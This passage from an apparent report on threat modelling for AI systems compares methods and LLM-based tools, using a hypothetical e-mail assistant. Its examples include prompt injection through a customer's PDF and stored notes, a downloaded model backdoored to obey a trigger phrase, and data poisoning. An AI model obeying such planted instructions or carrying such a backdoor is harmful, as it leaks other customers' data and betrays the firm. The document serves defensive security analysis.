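Prompt injection has since become much better known, at least among security staff. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models and worked in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' systems for attacks. The researchers asked them to assess five risks: invented output, bias, declining performance over time, over-reliance and data leaks. The list deliberately left out prompt injection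 and data poisoning, but participants repeatedly raised both themselves.

The two groups are too different to measure change by comparing them, since security specialists would probably have known more about attacks than machine learning developers in any year. Developers may still have a lot to learn. In the survey at the small German company, one developer called prompt injection an eye-opener. It would be useful to repeat the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues with developers who now build products on language models.

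Quick brainstorming becomes more competitive as knowledge of attacks spreads. In the worked case, if ten of the hidden threats became obvious, the structured method would overtake brainstorming after 9.2 hours instead of 6.4. But people who know about an attack can still miss places where it could happen. The people brainstorming thought of instructions hidden in an e-mail but overlooked the notes that the assistant writes into the customer records, where such an instruction could survive for months.

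### Methods that take about an hour

Some methods add a little structure to what people already know. In Security Fictions, a role-playing game by Nick Merrill, one person plays an enemy with a goal, such as finding out where a user is, and an engineer plays an insider who helps. Shostack estimates that a session takes 15 to 60 minutes once somebody has prepared the scenarios. Players are invited to set ethical concerns aside so that they can suggest things they might otherwise keep to themselves. In related work, a designer worked out how to impersonate another user with misleading Unicode symbols, which required more knowledge of the interface than of security.

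The Security Fictions game suits AI agents rather well because the engineer can play the agent. For the e-mail assistant, she would have only its permissions, and a colleague posing as a customer would try to persuade her to send another firm's orders. So far the evidence for the game is an exploratory trial in which developers enjoyed it and came up with realistic threats. Shostack cites no comparison with the same developers talking for an hour without the game.

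Shostack designed Elevation of Privilege, a card game with one suit for each STRIDE category. Each card has a hint, and players look for a way to apply it to a diagram of their system. The hint on one card is that an attacker might get information through a search indexer or a log. For the e-mail assistant, this would lead players to consider how it looks up old messages. Shostack says a game takes about an hour, including 5 to 15 minutes to draw the diagram, though he also gives a minimum of 30 minutes. His evidence that the game works is anecdotal and includes an account of companies that play it every week.

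In *Two Scenario Threat Modeling*, Kaplan-Moss reduces threat modelling to two scenarios. One is a worst case, which may be unlikely as long as it is possible. The other is fairly likely and would still do real damage. The team chooses both in an hour's meeting, and someone then spends a few more hours writing them out in detail, which makes them far more specific than a page of phrases. In his example, an attacker gets from a forgotten test website to a password for cloud storage, and then to a backup with 30% of the users' data.

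Kaplan-Moss says that two well-chosen scenarios can yield nearly as much useful insight as a much more thorough exercise. He knows of no formal study and relies on his own experience and on Nielsen's finding that a handful of test users reveal most usability problems. The comparison is weak because test users run into whatever is wrong with the interface, while a team picks scenarios it has already thought of. His method therefore does little to reveal threats that are hard to think of. He also recommends working as a group because brainstorming almost always goes better that way. Diehl and Stroebe found the opposite in experiments, so team members should write down candidate scenarios separately before they meet.

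### PHANTOM-B on the e-mail assistant

In July 2026, Shostack (2026) published *PHANTOM-B*, a set of eight prompts for systems that call a language model. The name is an acronym, like STRIDE. A team applies each prompt to each component that contains a language model. In the e-mail assistant, the only such component is the assistant itself, so at six minutes a prompt the analysis would take 48 minutes. It might produce the following list.

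| Prompt | What it refers to | Possible entry for the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | text that the model takes as an instruction | a customer's PDF tells the assistant to add another firm's orders |
| Hallucination | output that conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense | the report gives sales figures that appear in no record |
| Anthropomorphization | treating the model as if it had human traits or intentions | the only protection for other firms' data is a request to the model to be discreet |
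| Non-explainability | nobody can account for an answer or action | a customer disputes a figure, and no log links the report to its sources |
| Training issues | bad training data, planted or accidental | someone trained the downloaded model to obey any message with a certain phrase |
| Over-reliance | accepting output or granting control without enough oversight | the report sender mails drafts that no person has read |
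| Missing security engineering | ordinary security work that the team skipped | mail intake does not check who sent a message |
| Biases | skewed output inherited from the data or the training | reports are less accurate for customers who write in a second language |

The whiteboard list included the hidden instruction, the invented figures and the fake sender, but not the other five entries. Both lists are made up, so they illustrate the prompts but are not evidence that the prompts work. Shostack intends the prompts as prompts rather than categories, so nobody has to spend time deciding whether the unread drafts belong under over-reliance or hallucination.

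Apart from prompt injection and missing security engineering, all the prompts cover harm that can happen without an attacker, including accidentally bad training data. This is useful to a team responsible for the whole product, but a team worried about attacks could spend more than half its time on other things. No prompt directly covers the bill for 10,000 e-mails in a night or what the search index might reveal. A team could think of both under missing security engineering, but that heading is too broad to help much.

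Shostack, in *Why PHANTOM-B?*, gives the time as under an hour and mentions that his firm developed and validated the prompts with large cloud companies and banks. He gives no results from that work. The white paper also compares PHANTOM-B with other aids:

| Aid | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | low | low | low |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | low | medium | high |
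| Google SAIF | medium | low | high |
| MITRE ATLAS | high | high | high |
| MAESTRO | very high | high | not evaluated |

These ratings are Shostack's judgements, and he did not time users or count threats, but he does rate his own method lowest for detail. The prompts might therefore be a good way to decide where to look, and a catalogue could then supply the attack steps. The rating for MAESTRO deserves little weight because he judged how hard it is to learn without assessing the threats it helps people find.

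### The argument over long catalogues

PHANTOM-B came out of a complaint about existing AI threat catalogues. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy writes for Shostack's firm that its clients keep having the same three problems with them: the catalogues require a lot of training, they repeat threats that ordinary security work already covers, and some of their findings are academic or impossible to act on. Engineers who spend an afternoon on a catalogue and mostly find things they already knew lose interest in doing it again.

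Dandy gives no figures for these claims. The firm sells training and consulting, and the post advertises the new edition of Shostack's book, so it has a commercial reason to present the catalogues as too much work. The complaint about repetition fits the Japanese comparison, where most entries from STRIDE with AI additions were already on the plain STRIDE list. But whether repetition is a waste depends on the team. A company that has never done ordinary threat modelling needs to hear about ordinary security problems such as guessable invitation codes, and PHANTOM-B reserves one of its eight prompts for them.

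The point about findings that nobody can act on is harder to assess, because whether a team can act on a finding depends on how it reads the entry. Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", but a team that writes out the PDF attack in full can still act on it by restricting the assistant to one customer's records.

Threat catalogues are meant to be consulted during design work rather than read through in an afternoon. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) presents Microsoft's list of AI threats as a supplement to the company's existing threat modelling and a reference for design reviews. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives a reason to want a broad list. Threat modelling was developed for software with known code paths and predictable inputs, and AI systems break many of those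 assumptions. Engineers' experience with older software is therefore a poor guide to what they have missed.

Companies that train their own models also need a broad list of threats, since Shostack limits PHANTOM-B to companies that call a model. A company that downloads a model and connects it to its e-mail has much less use for entries about a training process it doesn't control. It still has to choose a model, though, and that model may have been poisoned. Shostack cites research in which roughly 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

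### Costs and benefits outside the hourly count

Figures for threats found per hour usually count only the time spent on analysis, not training. Shostack puts training for the more thorough methods at half a day to several days, compared with a few minutes for Security Fictions. Half a day of training for four people costs $3,200, twice as much as the two-hour session that follows, but spread over ten systems it adds only $320 to each. Training can also narrow what people look for. One Dutch participant found that teams shown a worked example tended to repeat the threats in it.

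Drawing the diagram takes longer than it should because the documentation is almost never up to date. If a two-hour session opens with a 45-minute introduction, the longest that Sion and colleagues mention, and the team then spends half an hour correcting the diagram, 45 minutes remain for finding threats. Productivity calculated over those 45 minutes would be 2.7 times the figure for the whole session.

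The facilitator's time is scarcer than the developers'. Several organisations had too few security staff to help every development team. One participant thought that teams could do 95% of the work themselves after seeing it done once, but that they needed a security expert for the rest. If a facilitator spends two hours in each session and four more writing the report, 100 threat models take 600 hours, about a third of a working year.

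Upkeep matters more for AI systems because they change often. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, from Shostack + Friends Blog, dates its diagrams for this reason. Suppose the company lets its e-mail assistant search the web. The search service is a new outside party with a flow in each direction. This adds eight questions to the original 52, two about the service and six about the flows. The team should also revisit its six answers about the assistant, because any website can now give it instructions.

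A new version of the model or a reworded prompt could change which hidden instructions the assistant follows, even though neither adds anything to the diagram or raises new questions. A team that reviews its threat model only when the architecture changes would miss this risk, so it needs a separate rule, such as repeating the prompt injection tests after every change of model or prompt. The Dutch participants liked the idea of software that reminds a team to reassess after a change, but none of their organisations had it.

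Counting hours also leaves out benefits. When a team draws its system together, someone usually mentions a part that colleagues had never heard of. New employees and penetration testers can later use the drawing. Brainstorming also spreads knowledge, for example when someone from support tells a developer that customers send PDFs, but the page of phrases it produces preserves little of that knowledge.

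A written analysis gives auditors and regulators evidence of what the company considered. That evidence has financial value for a bank, but perhaps none for a start-up with no regulator. But Dutch participants expected teams that were required to produce threat models to treat them as a box-ticking exercise, and one feared that people would stop writing problems down.

Reusing an up-to-date diagram could offset much of the initial effort by shortening the set-up for the next analysis, but most of the Dutch teams had not kept their diagrams current.

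## Language models as threat analysts

A language model can answer all 52 questions about the e-mail assistant in about a minute. It can answer a plain "what could go wrong?" just as fast, so searching for threats with a structured method takes hardly any longer than brainstorming. But someone still has to describe the system beforehand, so most of the structured method's set-up remains. Someone also has to read the output and decide which threats are real, so the hours once spent searching for threats are spent checking them instead.

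Using an outside company's model also carries a risk that a meeting doesn't, because the team sends that company a description of its own weak points. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, Batista (2025) reviewed every detail in a description of a Portuguese research institute's application before sharing it with such models, to protect the institute's privacy.

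### From a diagram to a list of threats

*Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025) describes a prototype built at the University of Zurich that looks for threats to AI systems using only a data flow diagram. Wäspi chose this input because teams have little documentation early in development. The prototype extends ThreatFinderAI and works in four steps.

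First, a parser converts the drawing into text. For the e-mail assistant, one line might read "mail intake, a process, sends plain text to the message archive, a data store".

The second step is retrieval. Threat catalogues are often too long for a model to take in at once, so the software has to select the relevant parts. It typically splits the catalogues into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a numerical representation of the text. It does the same with the description of the system being analysed, then retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the description's.

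In the third step, the model receives the diagram as text, the retrieved passages and an instruction to identify threats. In the last step, validation, a model checks whether the threats apply to the system. Wäspi kept identification and validation separate because a poor result from a combined process would not show which of the two had failed.

An error in an early step affects every later step. If the catalogue describes prompt injection through web pages and the diagram shows only e-mail, the software may not retrieve the passage, though the model may still suggest the threat from its training. A diagram also omits facts that determine whether a threat is real. The e-mail assistant's diagram shows that customer records flow to the assistant, but not that it can read *every* customer's records. Without that fact, the model can only suggest that another firm's orders might leak.

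Wäspi tried several models and retrieval settings and used interviews to find which combinations worked best. He concludes that the approach can be valuable for identifying and validating threats. Interviewees can judge whether a threat on a list makes sense, but they are less likely to notice one that is missing.

### Thirty seconds against forty hours

The largest claimed time saving comes from *ThreatGPT* (Zisad, 2025), which reports that its tool produces a threat model within 30 seconds, compared with more than 40 hours for a person. The tool gives Google's Gemini model the user's description of a system and over 50 example threat models to imitate. It then asks the user follow-up questions and refines its first draft.

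Zisad measured the 30-second figure by giving the tool three prompts about a drone delivery system, each of which took 20 to 30 seconds to answer. Nobody analysed the drone system by hand. The 40-hour figure for manual analysis comes from a white paper by Security Compass, which sells threat modelling software and has a commercial interest in making manual work look slow.

The two figures probably cover different work as well. A person's 40 hours may include meetings, diagrams and a report, while the 30 seconds exclude writing the description and reading the output. Student teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study needed 25.1 person-hours for a conventional system, including the write-up. Zisad also had no reference list and reports no check of whether the threats were valid, so his experiment measures only speed.

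Zisad's three prompts described the drone system in different levels of detail. One explained how its parts exchange data, one only named five components, and one gave only the system's name, so the model had to infer the rest. Zisad compared only the response times. Comparing the threats would have been more useful, because it would have shown how much a fuller description improves the list.

Grofsky (2025) gives a more modest figure for AegisShield, a tool he built for organisations with little security expertise. Given a description, it takes less than ten minutes to produce threats, risk ratings, countermeasures and test cases. He too takes his estimate for the manual alternative, several hours or even days, from other publications.

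### One match is enough

Unlike Zisad, Grofsky compared the output of his tool, AegisShield, with threats that experts had written. He collected 15 published case studies, mostly of conventional systems, which contained 243 of these threats. He ran the tool 30 times on each case study, which produced 8,100 threats, or 18 per run.

Grofsky then used software to compare the wording of the threats. It converted each threat into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Only threats in the same STRIDE category were compared, and the average similarity over 21,870 pairs was 0.51. That average means little, because even a perfect copy of the experts' list would produce many pairs of different threats.

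His main test was whether a run produced at least one pair with a similarity of 0.7 or more. In 14 of the 15 cases, significantly more than half of the runs passed. The test is very easy to meet. The average case had 16 expert threats, so a run that matched only one of them would pass with a coverage of about 6%.

The published counts allow a stricter calculation. Only 1,594 pairs reached the 0.7 threshold. Even if each of them matched a different expert threat within its run, the average run would have covered at most 22% of the experts' threats (1,594 out of 243 × 30). True coverage could be higher, since the same threat worded differently may score below the threshold.

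Similar wording can also hide an important difference. "The assistant sends a customer another firm's orders" and "the assistant sends a customer its own orders" share nearly all their words, but only the first describes a leak. The results also depend on the embedding model. Grofsky tried three and found that one missed obvious matches and another gave high scores to threats with little in common. He chose the third, which its makers had deprecated, because its scores looked the most reliable to him.

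He says the tool had no prior exposure to the experts' threats. The prompts did not include them, but he found the case studies through ordinary academic search engines, so the language model may well have seen some of them in training.

AegisShield also linked 85.4% of the threats to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. A link shows that a threat resembles a known technique, but the threat may still not apply to the system. In 93 cases, the model made up an entry's identifier. Software can easily detect this kind of error, but noticing a false statement about the system takes someone who knows it.

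### Training a model on threats to agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. To find threats, three image-reading models examine a diagram separately, and a fourth model merges their findings. The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams with threats already marked.

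Before this training, one of the models found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards it also found planted text in the agent's context and unsafe tool use. The model did improve on that diagram, but the researchers designed ASTRIDE to find these kinds of threat, so they were testing the model on what it had just been taught.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they report neither precision nor coverage. Their evidence is a few example outputs and graphs of the training error. They say the graphs show signs of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorised its training examples. They had set aside about 200 diagrams, a sixth of the total, for testing and could have calculated both measures from them.

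Merging three models' answers is a reasonable way to remove one model's odd mistakes, but models trained on the same diagrams are likely to miss the same threats.

### Four prompts for one application

Batista used SUNDIAL, a conventional web application for managing sustainability data, to test whether more elaborate instructions improve the output. She drew the application's diagram, wrote her own list of STRIDE threats as a reference, and used STRIDE GPT, a free tool, to generate threats with three language models.

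She used four prompts. The first was the tool's own, which asks for three or four threats in each STRIDE category. The second also had the model identify the application's outside dependencies, entry and exit points, assets and trust boundaries before extending the list. The third gave an example of a generic threat for each category and told the model to replace any threats like it. The fourth combined these additions.

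Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the results with Batista's list and scored them from 1 to 5. The table averages her published scores over the six categories, with three runs for each combination of prompt and model. The thesis dates from July 2025, and newer releases have since replaced all three models.

| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
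| STRIDE GPT's own | 2.83 | 3.23 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| With analysis of the system first | 2.65 | 3.40 | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| With generic threats to avoid | 2.74 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 3.12 |
| With both | 2.65 | 3.19 | 3.45 | 3.10 |

Batista concludes that no prompt is best for every model and category, which fits her data better than her abstract's claim that the combined prompt is the most effective across most categories. The combined prompt produced the highest single score in three of the six categories, but the tool's own prompt scored slightly higher on average. The differences are too small to rank the prompts.

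The second prompt is the closest equivalent to drawing the system before looking for threats. It raised one model's score and lowered the other two. This is weak evidence against drawing the system first, because the score measures similarity to Batista's list. The added instructions tell the models to look for further threats, and a valid threat that she had not thought of could lower the score.

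The examples of generic threats helped most with spoofing, where all three models scored higher. With the tool's own prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated a threat that could occur at any company, in which someone tricks employees into revealing their passwords. With the examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated one in which an attacker injects a script into the application's web page and steals the login token stored in the browser. Tampering threats lacked detail when the prompt included the examples, and two of the three models scored lower on them.

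Batista also tried three automatic measures of text similarity, including BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that two texts share. BLEU scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the three measures helped her assess how well the models had done. A language model used as a judge can recognise the same threat in different words, but the one she used was also one of the models under test, and it had the lowest scores.

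The reference list was not always better than the model's output, either. In her example for tampering, she lists outdated libraries in the infrastructure, which attackers may exploit. The model's entry is that an attacker who breaks into the part of the system that serves the web pages could change them, so that users unknowingly submit false data. This is more specific and describes a different attack, so a developer might want both entries.

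*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes a firmer standard. It compares ThreMoLIA, Jedrzejewski and colleagues' language-model approach, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on two deliberately flawed applications, a cloud system and a banking application. An analysis scores well if its threats cover the known flaws, so the reference list no longer depends on what one expert thought of. The list is still incomplete, so a generated threat that matches none of the known flaws may be real. The model may also have been trained on descriptions of the flaws if these are on the web.

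### A plain question against a structured one

None of these tests compares a model's answers to a plain "what could go wrong?" prompt with its answers to a structured prompt for the same system. Batista's simplest prompt already names the six STRIDE categories, so her test measures the effect of adding more structure.

The missing experiment would be cheap. Suppose researchers run each of the two prompts ten times on the same description of an AI system and ask for 18 threats each time. That gives 360 entries, which might come to 120 different threats after merging duplicates. Two assessors who each spend five minutes per threat would need 20 person-hours, or $4,000 at $200 an hour.

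Both prompts should ask for the same number of threats, because a prompt that asks for three in each of six categories will produce a longer list than a plain question. The assessors should see the threats without STRIDE headings, which would reveal the method used. A third prompt that repeats "what else?" would show whether any advantage comes from the categories or from making the model continue.

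The result would apply to language models and only loosely to people. A model doesn't get bored by a long list of questions, and its training data probably includes many descriptions of STRIDE, so it may give a similarly organised answer to the plain question. People might still need the structure even if the two prompts did equally well.

### Runs that disagree

A model can produce different threats from the same prompt. In Batista's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.77 for spoofing over three runs with the tool's own prompt, and the standard deviation was 0.81. GPT-4.5 varied much less, averaging 4.09 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Only 71 of Grofsky's 8,100 threats were duplicates across runs, though many of the others were probably the same threats reworded.

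Running the prompt several times and merging the lists increases both coverage and the number of invalid threats. Suppose a system has 20 threats that the model can find, each with a 50% chance of appearing in a run, and every run also adds eight invalid threats that appear in no other run.

| List | Valid threats | Invalid threats | Precision | Checking time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
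| One run | 10 | 8 | 56% | 1.5 hours |
| Five runs merged | 19.4 | 40 | 33% | 5 hours |
| Threats in at least two of five runs | 16.3 | 0 | 100% | 1.4 hours |

The last row looks ideal only because we assumed that invalid threats never recur. Real models repeat some of their mistakes, so a few invalid threats would remain. A team could still check the recurring threats first and then decide whether to read the rest.

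Running a model more times won't produce a threat that it has no basis for suggesting, such as an attack discovered after its training. Retrieval can supply information about newer attacks if the catalogue is up to date. Zisad acknowledges that ThreatGPT may miss emerging threats that its examples don't cover.

Retrieval does not help with facts nobody has written down. The colleague from customer support may know, for instance, that one large customer has its reports sent to a shared mailbox that former employees can still read. A model cannot suggest that threat unless someone tells it about the mailbox, and a person who thinks to mention the mailbox has already done much of the work of identifying the threat.

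Grofsky rated how thoroughly each case study described its system and found only weak correlations with the similarity scores, several of them negative. This seems to suggest that a fuller description makes little difference, but his test could hardly have detected the benefit of a detail like the shared mailbox. He had only 15 cases, and he notes that most were too general to include details such as the operating system.

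### The cost of checking

Suppose a model generates 100 threats, 60 of them valid, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing all 100 takes 500 minutes, or about 8.3 minutes per valid threat. At $200 an hour, each valid threat costs about $28. In the experiments where people used STRIDE on conventional software, each valid threat cost $111 to $400, so the saving looks large.

The comparison depends heavily on how many people check the threats. At their most focused, the truck maker's teams also needed about five minutes per threat, but with three or four people working together. If three people check the 100 threats together at that pace, they spend 25 person-hours, almost exactly what the student teams needed for their whole analysis, and the cost rises to $83 per valid threat.

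| Share of threats that are valid | One reviewer, minutes per valid threat | Three reviewers together, person-minutes per valid threat |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3 | 19 |
| 60% | 8.3 | 25 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 38 |
| 20% | 25 | 75 |

Describing the system adds to this cost. Four hours of one person's time would add $800, or about $13 for each of the 60 valid threats.

Many of the valid threats will also be ones that the team already had. If an hour's brainstorm and earlier security work had produced 40 of the 60, the 500 minutes of checking would yield 20 new threats, at 25 minutes each. The general formula is

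minutes per new valid threat = m / (p × u)

where m is the minutes needed to check one threat, p is precision and u is the share of valid threats that are new to the team. Asking a model for more threats is worthwhile only while p and u stay high enough. Both will probably fall as the list grows, because the model is likely to give the obvious threats early and then repeat itself or stretch a point.

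A second model could filter the list first, as in Wäspi's validation stage. If it passes 90% of the valid threats and 30% of the invalid ones, the reviewer has 66 threats to read instead of 100 and finishes in 5.5 hours. But the filter also removes six valid threats before any person sees them. If one of those would have caused most of the damage, missing it outweighs the three hours saved.

### Advice from a model, and a diagram

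These calculations assume that the reviewer always decides correctly. Mbaka and Tuma's group tested this assumption in the pilot for their planned experiment, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. After 4.5 hours of training, 41 master's students judged threats in two conventional scenarios: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers. Ten of the 20 threats were realistic, and the researchers had deliberately made up ten wrong ones.

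The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had a data flow diagram, one had to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for advice, one had both and one had neither.

| Help | Realistic threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model's advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

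Students with the model's advice accepted more realistic threats than those without it, but also more false ones. The advice seems to have made them more willing to accept threats, but not much better at telling realistic ones from false ones. Students with both aids did barely better than chance, which would give ten correct answers.

All 21 students in the two groups that received advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted its first answer. Most knew little about security, and they had to write a justification only for the threats they accepted. The model was already old in 2024, so today's models would probably give better advice, but reviewers may be no more willing to question it.

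The diagram did not help either. Students without one accepted more of the realistic threats, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), though the researchers do not consider it major. Each threat already came with its assumptions and the component it affected, so the diagram may have added little. A diagram may still help with finding threats, which is a broader task than judging ones already listed.

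These results are preliminary because each group had about ten students. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners, comparing those who get no help with those who get the model's advice, either alone or with a diagram. It is unclear whether any results from that experiment have been published.

Even so, the pilot gives a rough idea of how imperfect checking would change the list of 100 generated threats. Reviewers who decided like the students without help would keep 44 of the 60 valid threats and 12 of the 40 invalid ones, so 78% of the final list would be valid. Reviewers who decided like the students with both aids would take 8.3 hours and keep 49 valid and 30 invalid threats, which would raise the valid share of the list from 60% to 62%.
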